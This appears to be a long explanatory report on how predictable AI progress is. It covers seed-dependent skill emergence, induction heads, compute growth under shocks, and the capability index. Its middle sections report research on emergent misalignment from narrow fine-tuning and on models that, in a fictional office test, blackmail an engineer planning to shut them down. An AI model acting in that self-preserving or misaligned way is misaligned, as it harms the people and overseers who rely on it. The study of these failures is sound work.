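By the rule of thumb for comparing two reinforcement-learning methods, measuring the change in q reliably would take about 96 runs at each size.

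Zhao and colleagues checked whether the clusters were an artifact of the scoring rule, like the mirages Schaeffer described. They replaced accuracy with the highest loss on any token of the answer, which changes continuously as a model's predictions change. The runs still split into two groups, so the scoring rule does not explain the jump in this case.

The addition experiment also has a real threshold. Successful runs appeared suddenly once the models had three layers or, in a separate series that varied width, two attention heads per layer. (An attention head sets how much weight each earlier token gets in the next prediction.) Single-layer models were perfect on sums of the trained length but failed at the longer sums, however wide the models were. Most runs succeed only at sizes well above this threshold, so a study with one run per size would probably overestimate it.

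To approximate repeated runs of a larger model, the researchers took a version of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models, with 500 million weights and replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random values. They then trained it further on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They repeated this with 80 different random replacements for each mixture.

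When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 models scored near zero, worse than guessing, because they did not reply with one of the options. At 10%, one group stayed near zero and another reached at least 25%, the score for guessing among four options. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher. The split at 10% remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001). The distribution of losses on the training text had a single smooth peak across the 80 seeds.

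The two groups differed mainly in whether the models had relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question, a modest skill that the original model already had. The experiment is therefore good evidence that chance affects which skills a model picks up, but weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning. In a version three times as large, every restart at the 10% mixture scored at or above the guessing level. That version also made five passes through the data instead of two, so its size may not fully explain the improvement.

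### When a skill arrives during training

If a model's skill at the end of training depends on the seed, researchers can test copies saved during training to see when the skill appeared. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, using the ten seeds at each of five model sizes in PolyPythias. In their main task, the prompt contains a string of tokens, then repeats it without the last token, which the model has to supply.

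Among the smaller models, some runs never learned to do this in 143,000 steps, and the others learned it at widely varying times. All ten runs with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average. In each case, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy and the next. For most of training the copies are 1,000 steps apart, so the change took less than 1% of the run.

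The researchers traced the leap to attention heads. Just before it, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Just after it, one head focused on the previous token and another on the token to copy. To test whether this change caused the leap, the researchers imposed the later copy's attention patterns on the 16 most influential heads of the earlier copy, without changing its weights. The earlier copy then performed nearly as well as the later one. The rest of the network could evidently use these patterns before training had produced them.

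Some patterns are hard to learn because finding a nearly correct one doesn't improve a model's predictions. Baherwani and colleagues trained small models on a puzzle in which each output depends on three bits hidden among sixteen. The output is 1 if an odd number of those three bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Looking at only two of the three is no better than guessing, because the third can change the answer. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped suddenly each time a model found the right bits for one output. With 32 bits instead of sixteen, models made almost no progress in 10,000 steps except on the simplest patterns. When the researchers biased the models' attention towards the right bits, the models learned smoothly and almost at once.

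More heads shorten the search, and Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches on its own. In the simplest model of such a search, the chance of finding the pattern is the same at every step. If the average wait is as long as the run, the run has a 37% chance (e^−1) of ending without the skill. Four times as many heads cut the average wait to a quarter, and the chance of failure falls to about 2% (e^−4). Real skills need several heads to learn matching patterns, so these figures illustrate only the direction of the effect, which is that scale damps the seed's influence on a given skill.

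As developers train larger models, some skills still depend on luck, but they are harder skills. By the same calculation, a pattern four times as hard to find puts the larger model back at 37%. At about the size where every run could copy a string, most runs still could not finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

Making models larger can even increase the differences between runs. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 small models per setting to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules. One rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, as English does, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "The dog that can swim does bark", only the English rule gives "Does the dog that can swim bark?" Models with three layers scored around 70% on sentences that tell the rules apart, because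 they followed neither consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100% but some scored zero, because they had settled on a rule and which one depended on the seed.

All these experiments involve elementary skills and models with fewer than two billion weights. It is not yet known whether chance has a similar effect on valuable skills in the largest models. Outcomes are steadier when many skills are combined. Eric Michaud and colleagues have proposed that a language model's smooth loss curve is the sum of many sudden gains at different moments, and Baherwani and colleagues regard their results as support for this idea.

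### A skill that arrives on schedule

One early and simple pattern arrives at almost the same time whatever the seed. An induction head is an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated sequence. If "Ada Lovelace" occurs early in a text, the head makes "Lovelace" more likely after the next "Ada". Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with many combinations of batch size and context size (the number of tokens a model reads at once) and fitted a formula for the moment when such heads form:

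U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

U is the number of training steps, B the number of sequences in a batch and C the number of tokens in each sequence. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps for batches of 16 and about 780 for batches of 512. With larger batches, the heads form after fewer steps but more training text.

Aoyama and colleagues repeated six combinations with three seeds, and the timing varied little. Across models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, the token counts predicted by the formula had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed counts. This somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy. Both counts depend on the tokens per step, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million, so they would rise and fall together even if the predicted step were often wrong.

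Aoyama and colleagues found that model size had no effect on when induction heads form, whereas Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models learn to copy sooner. These results can differ because an induction head counts as formed when a single head shows the right pattern, but a correct answer requires several heads to work together. Aoyama and colleagues also saw accuracy on repeated sequences improve slightly after the heads formed. So it can be easy to forecast when a basic component will form, even when a skill that uses it is harder to forecast.

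For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about step 390. According to Fehlauer and colleagues, models with different seeds start to use context and become less alike during the period that includes this step. Probably every run forms induction heads at about that time, and the runs then differ in what develops from those heads.

Induction heads form only if the training data passes a threshold. Aoyama and colleagues generated text in which they controlled how often a token recurred and how often the same token followed it again. When recurrences made up a tenth of the text, the heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 20% of the time or less. Near the threshold, a slight change in the training text would determine whether a model forms induction heads.

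### A narrow lesson that spreads

Developers shape a model's character mostly after it has learned to predict text. One method is fine-tuning, which continues training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. This small change can have effects far beyond the subject of the examples.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer ordinary programming requests with code that had hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, while models fine-tuned on matched control examples did not. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned if it acts against the values its developers meant it to have.

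Other researchers have reproduced the effect with different models and subjects. *Selective Generalization* produced it by fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on harmful medical advice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) did the same with Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, and risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and the average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2.

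These rates depend on how researchers define a misaligned answer. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) followed a common procedure in *An Emergent Mirage*. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights on 6,000 financial questions with risky answers, then asked it eight harmless questions 50 times each. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, with the coherence threshold excluding nonsense. A standard test with harmful requests showed no strong effect, and the fine-tuned model had become worse mainly at answering harmless questions.

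Even within one model, fine-tuning on a narrow task damages some answers more than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how badly it would answer them afterward. They also varied the learning schedule to see if a model could learn the narrow task equally well but behave better elsewhere, and found no strong example. The damage therefore seems to depend more on the data and the original model than on incidental details of the fine-tuning run.

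Stronger models are also more vulnerable than weaker ones, according to Owain Evans, director of the research group Truthful AI, in an interview summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi. His leading explanation is that fine-tuning can change the model's conception of the character it is playing. A model that predicts text has learned to imitate many kinds of writer. Fine-tuning it on thousands of reckless financial answers could teach it thousands of separate facts about finance, or it could shift the model towards imitating the kind of adviser who gives such answers. That one shift would account for all the examples, and such an adviser would behave badly in other matters too.

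The experiment on Llama offers some support for this explanation. The researchers took a direction in the original model's internal activity that corresponds to honesty and added it to the misaligned model's activity. This one general correction reduced the share of misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20% and 25%, depending on the method. But the same correction might well improve a model that had gone wrong in some other way, so the result fits the explanation without establishing it.

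How long the change lasts is a separate question from how far it spreads. Rao and colleagues trained their misaligned model on safe answers to the same financial questions, and about 40 examples appeared to cure it. It then stayed well behaved even when they gave it the risky answers again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and this irrelevant difference had produced much of the apparent damping. After they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the risky answers could misalign the model a second time.

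### Alignment training that stays narrow

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has found that good examples often don't spread as easily as bad ones. Its interpretability team reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether models in a fictional office would pursue their goals by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut them down. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases, averaged over three tests. In their first attempt to lower the rate, the researchers gave it about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15%.

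The researchers then generated new examples with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about an AI's role in the world, and deleted the instructions before training. The AI in these examples still declined, but it was more likely to explain its ethical reasons. Training on them cut the rate to about 3%, and a set nearly three times as large cut it to about 1%.

Three million tokens of a very different kind of example worked about as well as about 85 million tokens of declined temptations. In these examples, a human user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, but the AI faces no temptation itself and takes no action. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the rate was 19%.

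The advice also carried over better to other situations. The model trained on it did best in a broader automated audit. Training on temptations like those in the test reduced misbehaviour in the test but not in the audit, so the test alone would have overstated the improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such temptations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

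Kutasov and colleagues used Anthropic's models, mostly its smaller ones, and do not claim to know why all their methods work. They also acknowledge that their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

### What decides how far a change spreads

Economists have studied a similar problem in employee training. *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) models an agent who follows instructions in situations that training covers and acts on its own bias everywhere else. The agent also adjusts its bias to a compromise between its old preferences and the behaviour that training demands.

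A simple case with squared errors shows the effect. Let the right action be 0 in every situation and the agent's bias be 1. Training covers a fifth of the situations and prescribes an action a in them. If the agent gives its old and new preferences equal weight, its new bias is

b = 0.8 + 0.2a

Prescribing the right action, a = 0, lowers the bias to 0.8 in the situations that training never reached. Overcorrecting to a = −0.55 lowers it to 0.69 and gives the smallest total error, even though the agent now errs in the trained situations. Training affects the untrained situations because a single number governs the agent's behaviour everywhere. If the bias can take any value in any situation, training on a fifth of the situations gives the agent no reason to change in the rest.

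A language model has enough weights to treat many situations separately, so how far training spreads to other situations depends on whether the examples are easier to learn as one general change or as a narrow habit. A model with almost any character could decline to blackmail an engineer, including one that merely recognises this sort of test. Fewer characters would give advice that explains why a shortcut would be wrong, and the reasons in that advice also apply to other situations. Sonnet 4 also declined most of the temptations before any extra training, so examples of refusal alone probably taught it little.

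A model's behavior also depends on the character it associates with itself. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They suspect that the model treated the scene as fiction and acted as AIs in fiction often do. To change how the model expects an AI to act, they trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although many of the stories were about difficult but ordinary conversations.

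Earlier training can also determine what later examples teach. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discussed different sets of intended values, then gave them identical fine-tuning. This small earlier difference led the models to generalise from the same examples to different values. A developer who examined only the fine-tuning data would have found no difference.

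Later training sometimes erases such a difference and sometimes preserves it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in situations close to those documents, but that the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In realistic conversations and tasks, models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs behaved much the same as models trained on documents about bad ones. In Anthropic's experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents survived reinforcement learning. The companies used different documents, models and later training, and neither result shows which of these differences explains the different outcomes.

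Developers can search for training methods that generalize, even if they don't fully understand those methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents could aim at existing public benchmarks for these failures, which they could not do for a trait that nobody has thought to measure.

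Removing an unwanted trait is harder when nobody knows which examples carry it. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits that a version of Google's Gemini had picked up from the model that wrote its training answers, including confusion about dates and a tendency to blackmail in the fictional office. Filtering out answers that showed a trait often failed to remove it from Gemini. Deleting some small sets of prompts made no difference, but keeping those prompts and having another model write the answers removed both traits. Deletion presumably failed because the other examples still carried the traits, while the new answers taught the model something different.

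## Computing power under shocks

A scaling law predicts a model's loss for a given amount of computing power, but not how fast that amount will grow. Growth depends on chip factories, construction sites and budgets. The best evidence on how growth responds to shocks comes from the trends after a few large disturbances.

### Growth rates that are easy to confuse

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which the research group updated on 5 November 2026, gives these rates:

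| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train a frontier language model | 5 times | since 2020 |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter | 2.5 times | since 2024 (about 6 times in 2023) |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 1.49 times | since 2023 |

A data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly the consumption of a million US homes, takes about two years to build.

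Training runs can grow faster than chip sales because developers run them for longer and put more of the world's chips into a single machine. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the largest company-owned systems became about 3 times as powerful each year from 2019 to 2025, while the largest training runs lasted 1.4 times as long each year. Together, these imply that training compute grew 4.2 times a year, which matches an earlier estimate for training runs. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year and chip sales 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of new computing power would double every year. That share cannot keep doubling, so growth in training compute must eventually slow towards growth in chip sales.

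Performance per dollar has improved very unevenly around its average rate. Epoch AI estimates that it rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips. A forecaster who extended the 6% trend in mid-2024 would have missed most of the gain that followed.

### Shocks that shift the level

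A simple model for trends of this kind is the random walk with drift, which J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond (2016) used in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* to forecast the costs of 53 technologies. If X is the quantity, then

ln X(next year) = ln X(this year) + μ + shock

The drift μ is the usual growth, and the shock is random and averages zero. Each year starts from where the last one ended, so a bad year lowers every later value by the same ratio, but the growth rate recovers at once.

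If training compute stops growing for six months and then resumes its fivefold annual growth, it stays lower than it would have been without the pause by a factor of 5^0.5, or about 2.2, unless growth later speeds up. To return to the original path within two years of resuming, compute would have to grow about 7.5-fold (5^1.25) each year.

Forecasts from this model get worse slowly. Someone who has m years of data and looks τ years ahead makes two errors: the future shocks add up, and the past shocks have distorted the estimate of the drift. If σ is the standard deviation of a yearly shock, the variance of the combined error is

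σ² (τ + τ²/m)

With six years of data and a σ of 0.3, the typical error is a factor of 1.4 after one year and 2.5 after five. A quantity that grows fivefold a year grows about 3,000-fold in five years, and a factor of 2.5 is about seven months of that growth. In a chaotic system, the error grows exponentially.

The effect of a halt also depends on whether it interrupts only deliveries or also delays factory expansion. Suppose buyers receive no chips for one quarter, but factories keep expanding and afterwards deliver as much as they would have anyway. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the latest quarter accounts for about 20% of all the computing power ever sold, so the world's stock is about 20% smaller than it would have been. As the stock grows, the missing chips fall to 8% of it after one year and 3% after two, so the difference is damped. If the halt also delays factory expansion, every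 later quarter's output is lower and the gap persists.

The 2023 surge in chip sales looks like an upward shock that persisted. Sales grew about sixfold that year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and no slump followed to cancel the gain. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* goes back only to 2022, so the normal growth rate before the surge is uncertain.

### The DeepSeek sell-off

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, amid claims that its training had been unusually efficient. Share prices fell about a week later, after early figures on its use and outside analyses had circulated. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that Nvidia's shares fell 17.0% between the close on 24 January and the close on 27 January, and an index of semiconductor companies fell 9.1%. Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value on the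 27th, the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street, according to *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. Fortune (2025) described a wider selloff that included other chip companies and Oracle, which rents out computing power.

Investors had a plausible reason to sell, since developers might buy fewer chips if a good model needs much less computing power. The largest buyers nevertheless raised their spending. On 4 February Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced capital spending of about $75 billion for 2025, and two days later Amazon announced about $100 billion, both well above their 2024 spending.

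Chip purchases kept rising too. The figures below add up Epoch AI's estimates for 24 types of AI chip, in 2025 dollars. The last column weights the spending on each type by its performance per dollar.

| Quarter | Spending | Increase on the previous quarter | Computing power bought (end of 2024 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | $38.5 billion | 19% | 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | $42.0 billion | 9% | 1.4 |
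| April–June 2025 | $42.9 billion | 2% | 1.7 |
| July–September 2025 | $50.9 billion | 19% | 2.3 |
| October–December 2025 | $60.1 billion | 18% | 2.8 |

Computing power grew 2.8-fold in a year, slightly above the trend, so it shows no gap. Spending is less clear. It rose by about 20% in each of the last three quarters of 2024, slowed for half a year, then returned to nearly the old rate. By the end of 2025 it was about 25% below where the 2024 rate would have taken it, much as a random walk would stay below its earlier path after a bad half-year.

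DeepSeek probably explains little of that slow half-year. Buyers order chips well ahead, so a sell-off at the end of January could hardly have affected deliveries before April. In the second quarter, a new US licence rule cut sales of a chip made for China by $2.6 billion, and without that drop spending would have risen by about 8%. The change to Blackwell was also under way. The sell-off may still have affected orders, but any effect was far smaller than the fall in Nvidia's share price.

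A chipmaker's share price reflects investors' guesses about many years of future profit, so it can fall by a sixth in a day without anyone cancelling a chip order. Investors can also revise these guesses with experience. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, Nvidia's shares fell only 4.6%, while those of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI fell 35.1%. Other news moved prices during both episodes, so Nvidia's smaller fall is only weak evidence that investors had learned from the first.

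### Why the orders continued

Cheaper computing can increase total spending on it. William Stanley Jevons noticed this in 1865, when more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Let ε, the elasticity of demand, measure how strongly use responds to price:

use ∝ price^(−ε), so spending ∝ price^(1−ε)

Suppose a new method halves the computing power that each task needs, which halves the price of the task. If the price elasticity of demand for tasks, ε, is 1.5, people run 2.8 times as many tasks and spend 41% more on computing. If ε is 0.5, they run 41% more tasks and spend 29% less. Investors who sold Nvidia because of DeepSeek's efficiency were in effect betting that ε was below 1.

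The chip data are consistent with an ε above 1 but don't establish it. Buyers in 2025 got 91% more performance per dollar than in 2024 and spent 63% more. If the lower price alone caused the extra spending, ε would be about 1.75. Demand for AI was also growing for other reasons, such as better models, so ε is probably lower.

Shortage provides a second buffer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for language model tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. While buyers are waiting for chips, another buyer can replace any who drops out, so total sales stay the same.

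Replacement also keeps the record for the largest data centre on trend. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that the site holding it has kept changing. In September 2024 the Colossus 1 site in Memphis raised the record from the equivalent of 80,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, to 100,000, and later to 200,000. In June 2025 a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, reached 300,000. If Colossus 1 had never opened and everything else had gone ahead, the record would have been lower for less than ten months and the same after that. Because the record is the maximum over many sites, it damps the failure of any one of them, provided the others do not fail too.

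Spare capacity protects training runs in a similar way. From 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned systems had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Companies use the rest for experiments and serving customers, so a late data center may delay that work before it delays an important training run.

Long construction times damp the effect of short scares on the supply of computing power. A company that has already paid for most of a data centre gains little by abandoning it. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) cites an estimate of about $1,000 a year for the electricity an H100 uses, while the chip can earn over $15,000 a year in rent. Its owner would therefore keep it running even if the price of power rose sharply.

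The same delay can also hide the damage from a shock. If companies stopped starting new gigawatt sites for three months, sites already under construction would still open on schedule, and the shortfall would appear only about two years later. Smooth growth in the year after a shock is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the shock had little effect. For the DeepSeek shock, spending plans are more informative than the sites that opened in 2025. By mid-2026, capital spending by the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, had quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023, in line with Epoch AI's earlier projection.

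### Export controls on chips for China

The DeepSeek sell-off lasted days, but US controls on chip exports have been in force since October 2022. They disturb purchases every quarter, so they are more like the faulty code in a training run than the single changed weight. The resulting gap in computing power can grow year after year even if no feedback amplifies it.

Nvidia responded to the early rules by designing chips that just met them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) trace the sequence:

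| Date | Change | Response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US limits on chips that combine high arithmetic speed with fast networking | Nvidia sells China the A800 and H800, with slower networking but almost full arithmetic speed |
| October 2023 | US rules cover those chips too | Nvidia sells the H20, with about 15% of the arithmetic speed of its best chip of the time |
| April 2025 | The H20 needs a US licence | Sales collapse and smuggling increases |
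| July 2025 | The US lifts the H20 restriction | China restricts imports of the H20 itself |

The first rule barely reduced what China could buy. In the year before October 2023, the A800 and H800 brought in about 20% of Nvidia's AI chip revenue, according to Epoch AI. The H20 brought in about 13% from February 2024 to April 2025, but it provided about a third as much computing power per dollar as the H100, so it accounted for roughly 5% of the computing power Nvidia sold. By the end of 2025, H20 sales had fallen to zero, yet world spending on chips was at a record high.

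The timing suggests that the rules caused much of the decline in China's share. Chinese customers kept buying heavily while they could get nearly full-speed chips, even as demand surged elsewhere. Their share fell after each tighter rule. Some of the 2023 purchases may have been stockpiling against the next ban, which would make the later fall look steeper than it was.

Estimates of China's share of the world's computing power differ mainly in what they count. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts it at about 20% at the start of 2019, about 40% at the start of 2022 and about 15% in March 2025. Its dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputers, and the peak may be an artefact of the missing data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen over time. This estimate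 leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

ChinaTalk includes both and reaches a total equivalent to 2.8 million H100s, about an eighth of the world's supply:

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 |

The total could be anywhere from 1.8 to 4.8 million, and rented chips are the least certain part. The comparison also undervalues the H20 because it is based on peak arithmetic speed. The H20 has very fast memory and, according to ChinaTalk, is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models.

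Smuggling has offset part of China's loss of computing power without closing the gap. It damps the shock because a wider gap makes each smuggled chip worth more, which encourages more smuggling. Epoch AI reports resale prices of up to twice the manufacturer's. Its median estimate of smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which is higher than ChinaTalk's estimate. This equals about a third of China's computing power but only 3% of the world's.

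Chinese production is also too small to close the gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, because it will make about a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the performance. Its main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei also obtained smuggled memory equal to ten times the entire Chinese supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11%.

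Construction is not what limits China's computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to track a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Buildings there take about two years on average. But in August 2026 the whole site had computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100s, while Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known data centre, has the equivalent of 1.5 million.

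So China's computing power has kept growing, but more slowly than the rest of the world's. The rules shaped that outcome only because US officials kept revising them as Nvidia found ways around each version. Changing the rules could also quickly reverse much of it. In 2026 the US opened a route for exporting the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to China. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed, so such a shipment would roughly double ChinaTalk's total.

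### Longer runs, power and borrowed money

Some limits on growth require no shock at all. Since 2020 frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year, and Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. A developer with a fixed release date can start early and train for longer, or wait and train with better chips and methods. If the value of waiting grows at a rate g, a run of length d achieves

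d × e^(−gd)

relative to a developer who could use the newest technology throughout. This is largest when d = 1/g. Algorithms improve about 3-fold a year and chips about 1.35-fold, so g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

On current trends, runs will reach that length around May 2027, though the estimate ranges from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing replaced the growth that came from longer runs, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5. After three years, it would be 2.7 times lower than on the old trend, and the ratio would keep growing. Developers can compensate by adding chips faster, which takes more money and power.

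Power has so far kept up with the growth in computing partly because chips have become more efficient. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site doubles every ten months, while the record for computing capacity doubles every seven. Power therefore grows 2.3-fold a year and computing 3.3-fold, so computing per watt grows about 1.4-fold. If that improvement paused, builders would need much more electricity for the same growth in computing. A power shortage might not show up in chip sales at first, because sales figures include delivered chips that are not yet running in a data centre.

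Funding has become a more serious weak point since the DeepSeek sell-off. In early 2025 the largest buyers could pay for their data centres out of current income, so a fall in share prices did not reduce construction. By the first quarter of 2026, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking had doubled from 0.7% to 1.4% of US GDP, according to Epoch AI. In June Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

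A company with negative free cash flow has to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. Zero free cash flow is therefore a kind of threshold, below which a loss of confidence can slow construction by raising the cost of borrowing. A second sell-off as large as the first could thus do more damage to construction. For now, lenders seem willing. In August 2026 Epoch AI examined Anthropic's plans and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

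### Small shocks and one large dependence

The war in Iran, which began at the end of February 2026, tested several of these buffers at once. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped, cutting off a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas and about a third of its helium, which chip factories need. Gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%. Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* (2026) described the AI build-out as the latest project harmed by fragile supply chains. Two weeks earlier, Epoch AI had expected little effect on chip production even if the closure lasted many months.

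The reason was the high profit on chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, spent about $3 billion on electricity in 2024, less than 3% of its revenue. Nvidia might sell a chip for $40,000 and pay its suppliers, mainly TSMC, $10,000, of which perhaps half is their profit. Power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten production, and chipmakers can outbid hospitals and other users for scarce helium. Epoch AI was less confident about data centres planned in Europe and Asia, where a 10–20% rise in total costs could end some projects. It was also less confident about investment from the Gulf states, which supply tens of billions of dollars a year.

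Later figures mostly support Epoch AI's forecast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total computing power of shipped TPUs, the chips that Google designs with Broadcom, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Growth in total chip sales may have slowed a little, but Epoch AI finds the slowdown statistically insignificant and suggests that it may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Data centres that companies cancelled because of the war would not have been finished yet anyway, because they take so long to build.

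All these shocks left the main factories running. They affected the price of an input, investors' mood or one country's access, and other buyers, suppliers or sites could make up the difference. These alternatives offer less protection than the number of companies suggests. Epoch AI estimates that five US companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A buyer can replace Nvidia's chips with Google's, but both depend on TSMC, and two of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory are in South Korea.

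A blockade of Taiwan or a major earthquake there would therefore hit nearly every supplier at once, and the AI industry has never been through such an event. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* rates China as 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the US, so the shock would not favour China. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a year without new chips would leave the stock at a third of what it would otherwise have been. If TSMC could then return to its planned output, the gap would shrink as new chips far outnumbered the missing ones. The gap would persist if TSMC had also lost a year of building factories.

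## The capability frontier when a laboratory slips or pauses

A developer with plenty of computing power can still fall behind if its ideas fail, a large training run goes badly or a release slips. The capability frontier, the best score any released model has achieved by a given date, shows how much one company's setback matters to the technology as a whole.

### How the index works

No single benchmark can track the frontier for long, because models eventually solve nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges many benchmarks into one scale, 41 of them according to Epoch AI. The method comes from educational testing, which has to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

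score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from the known scores, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

The effect of an extra point on a model's score depends on the benchmark. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more points on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, but about 35 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08. On each benchmark, an extra point multiplies the odds of success (the score divided by its shortfall from 100%) by a fixed factor, e^α, where α is the slope. A gap that stays the same in points is therefore a constant ratio of odds, so it persists in the sense used for exponential quantities.

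The estimates ignore release dates, so nothing in the method forces scores to rise in a straight line over time.

### A straight line since September 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 for models without this feature. The table starts a line at o1-mini's score of 136.6 and adds 14 points a year:

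| Model | Release | Line | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 140.3 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 149.3 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.2 | 153.1 |
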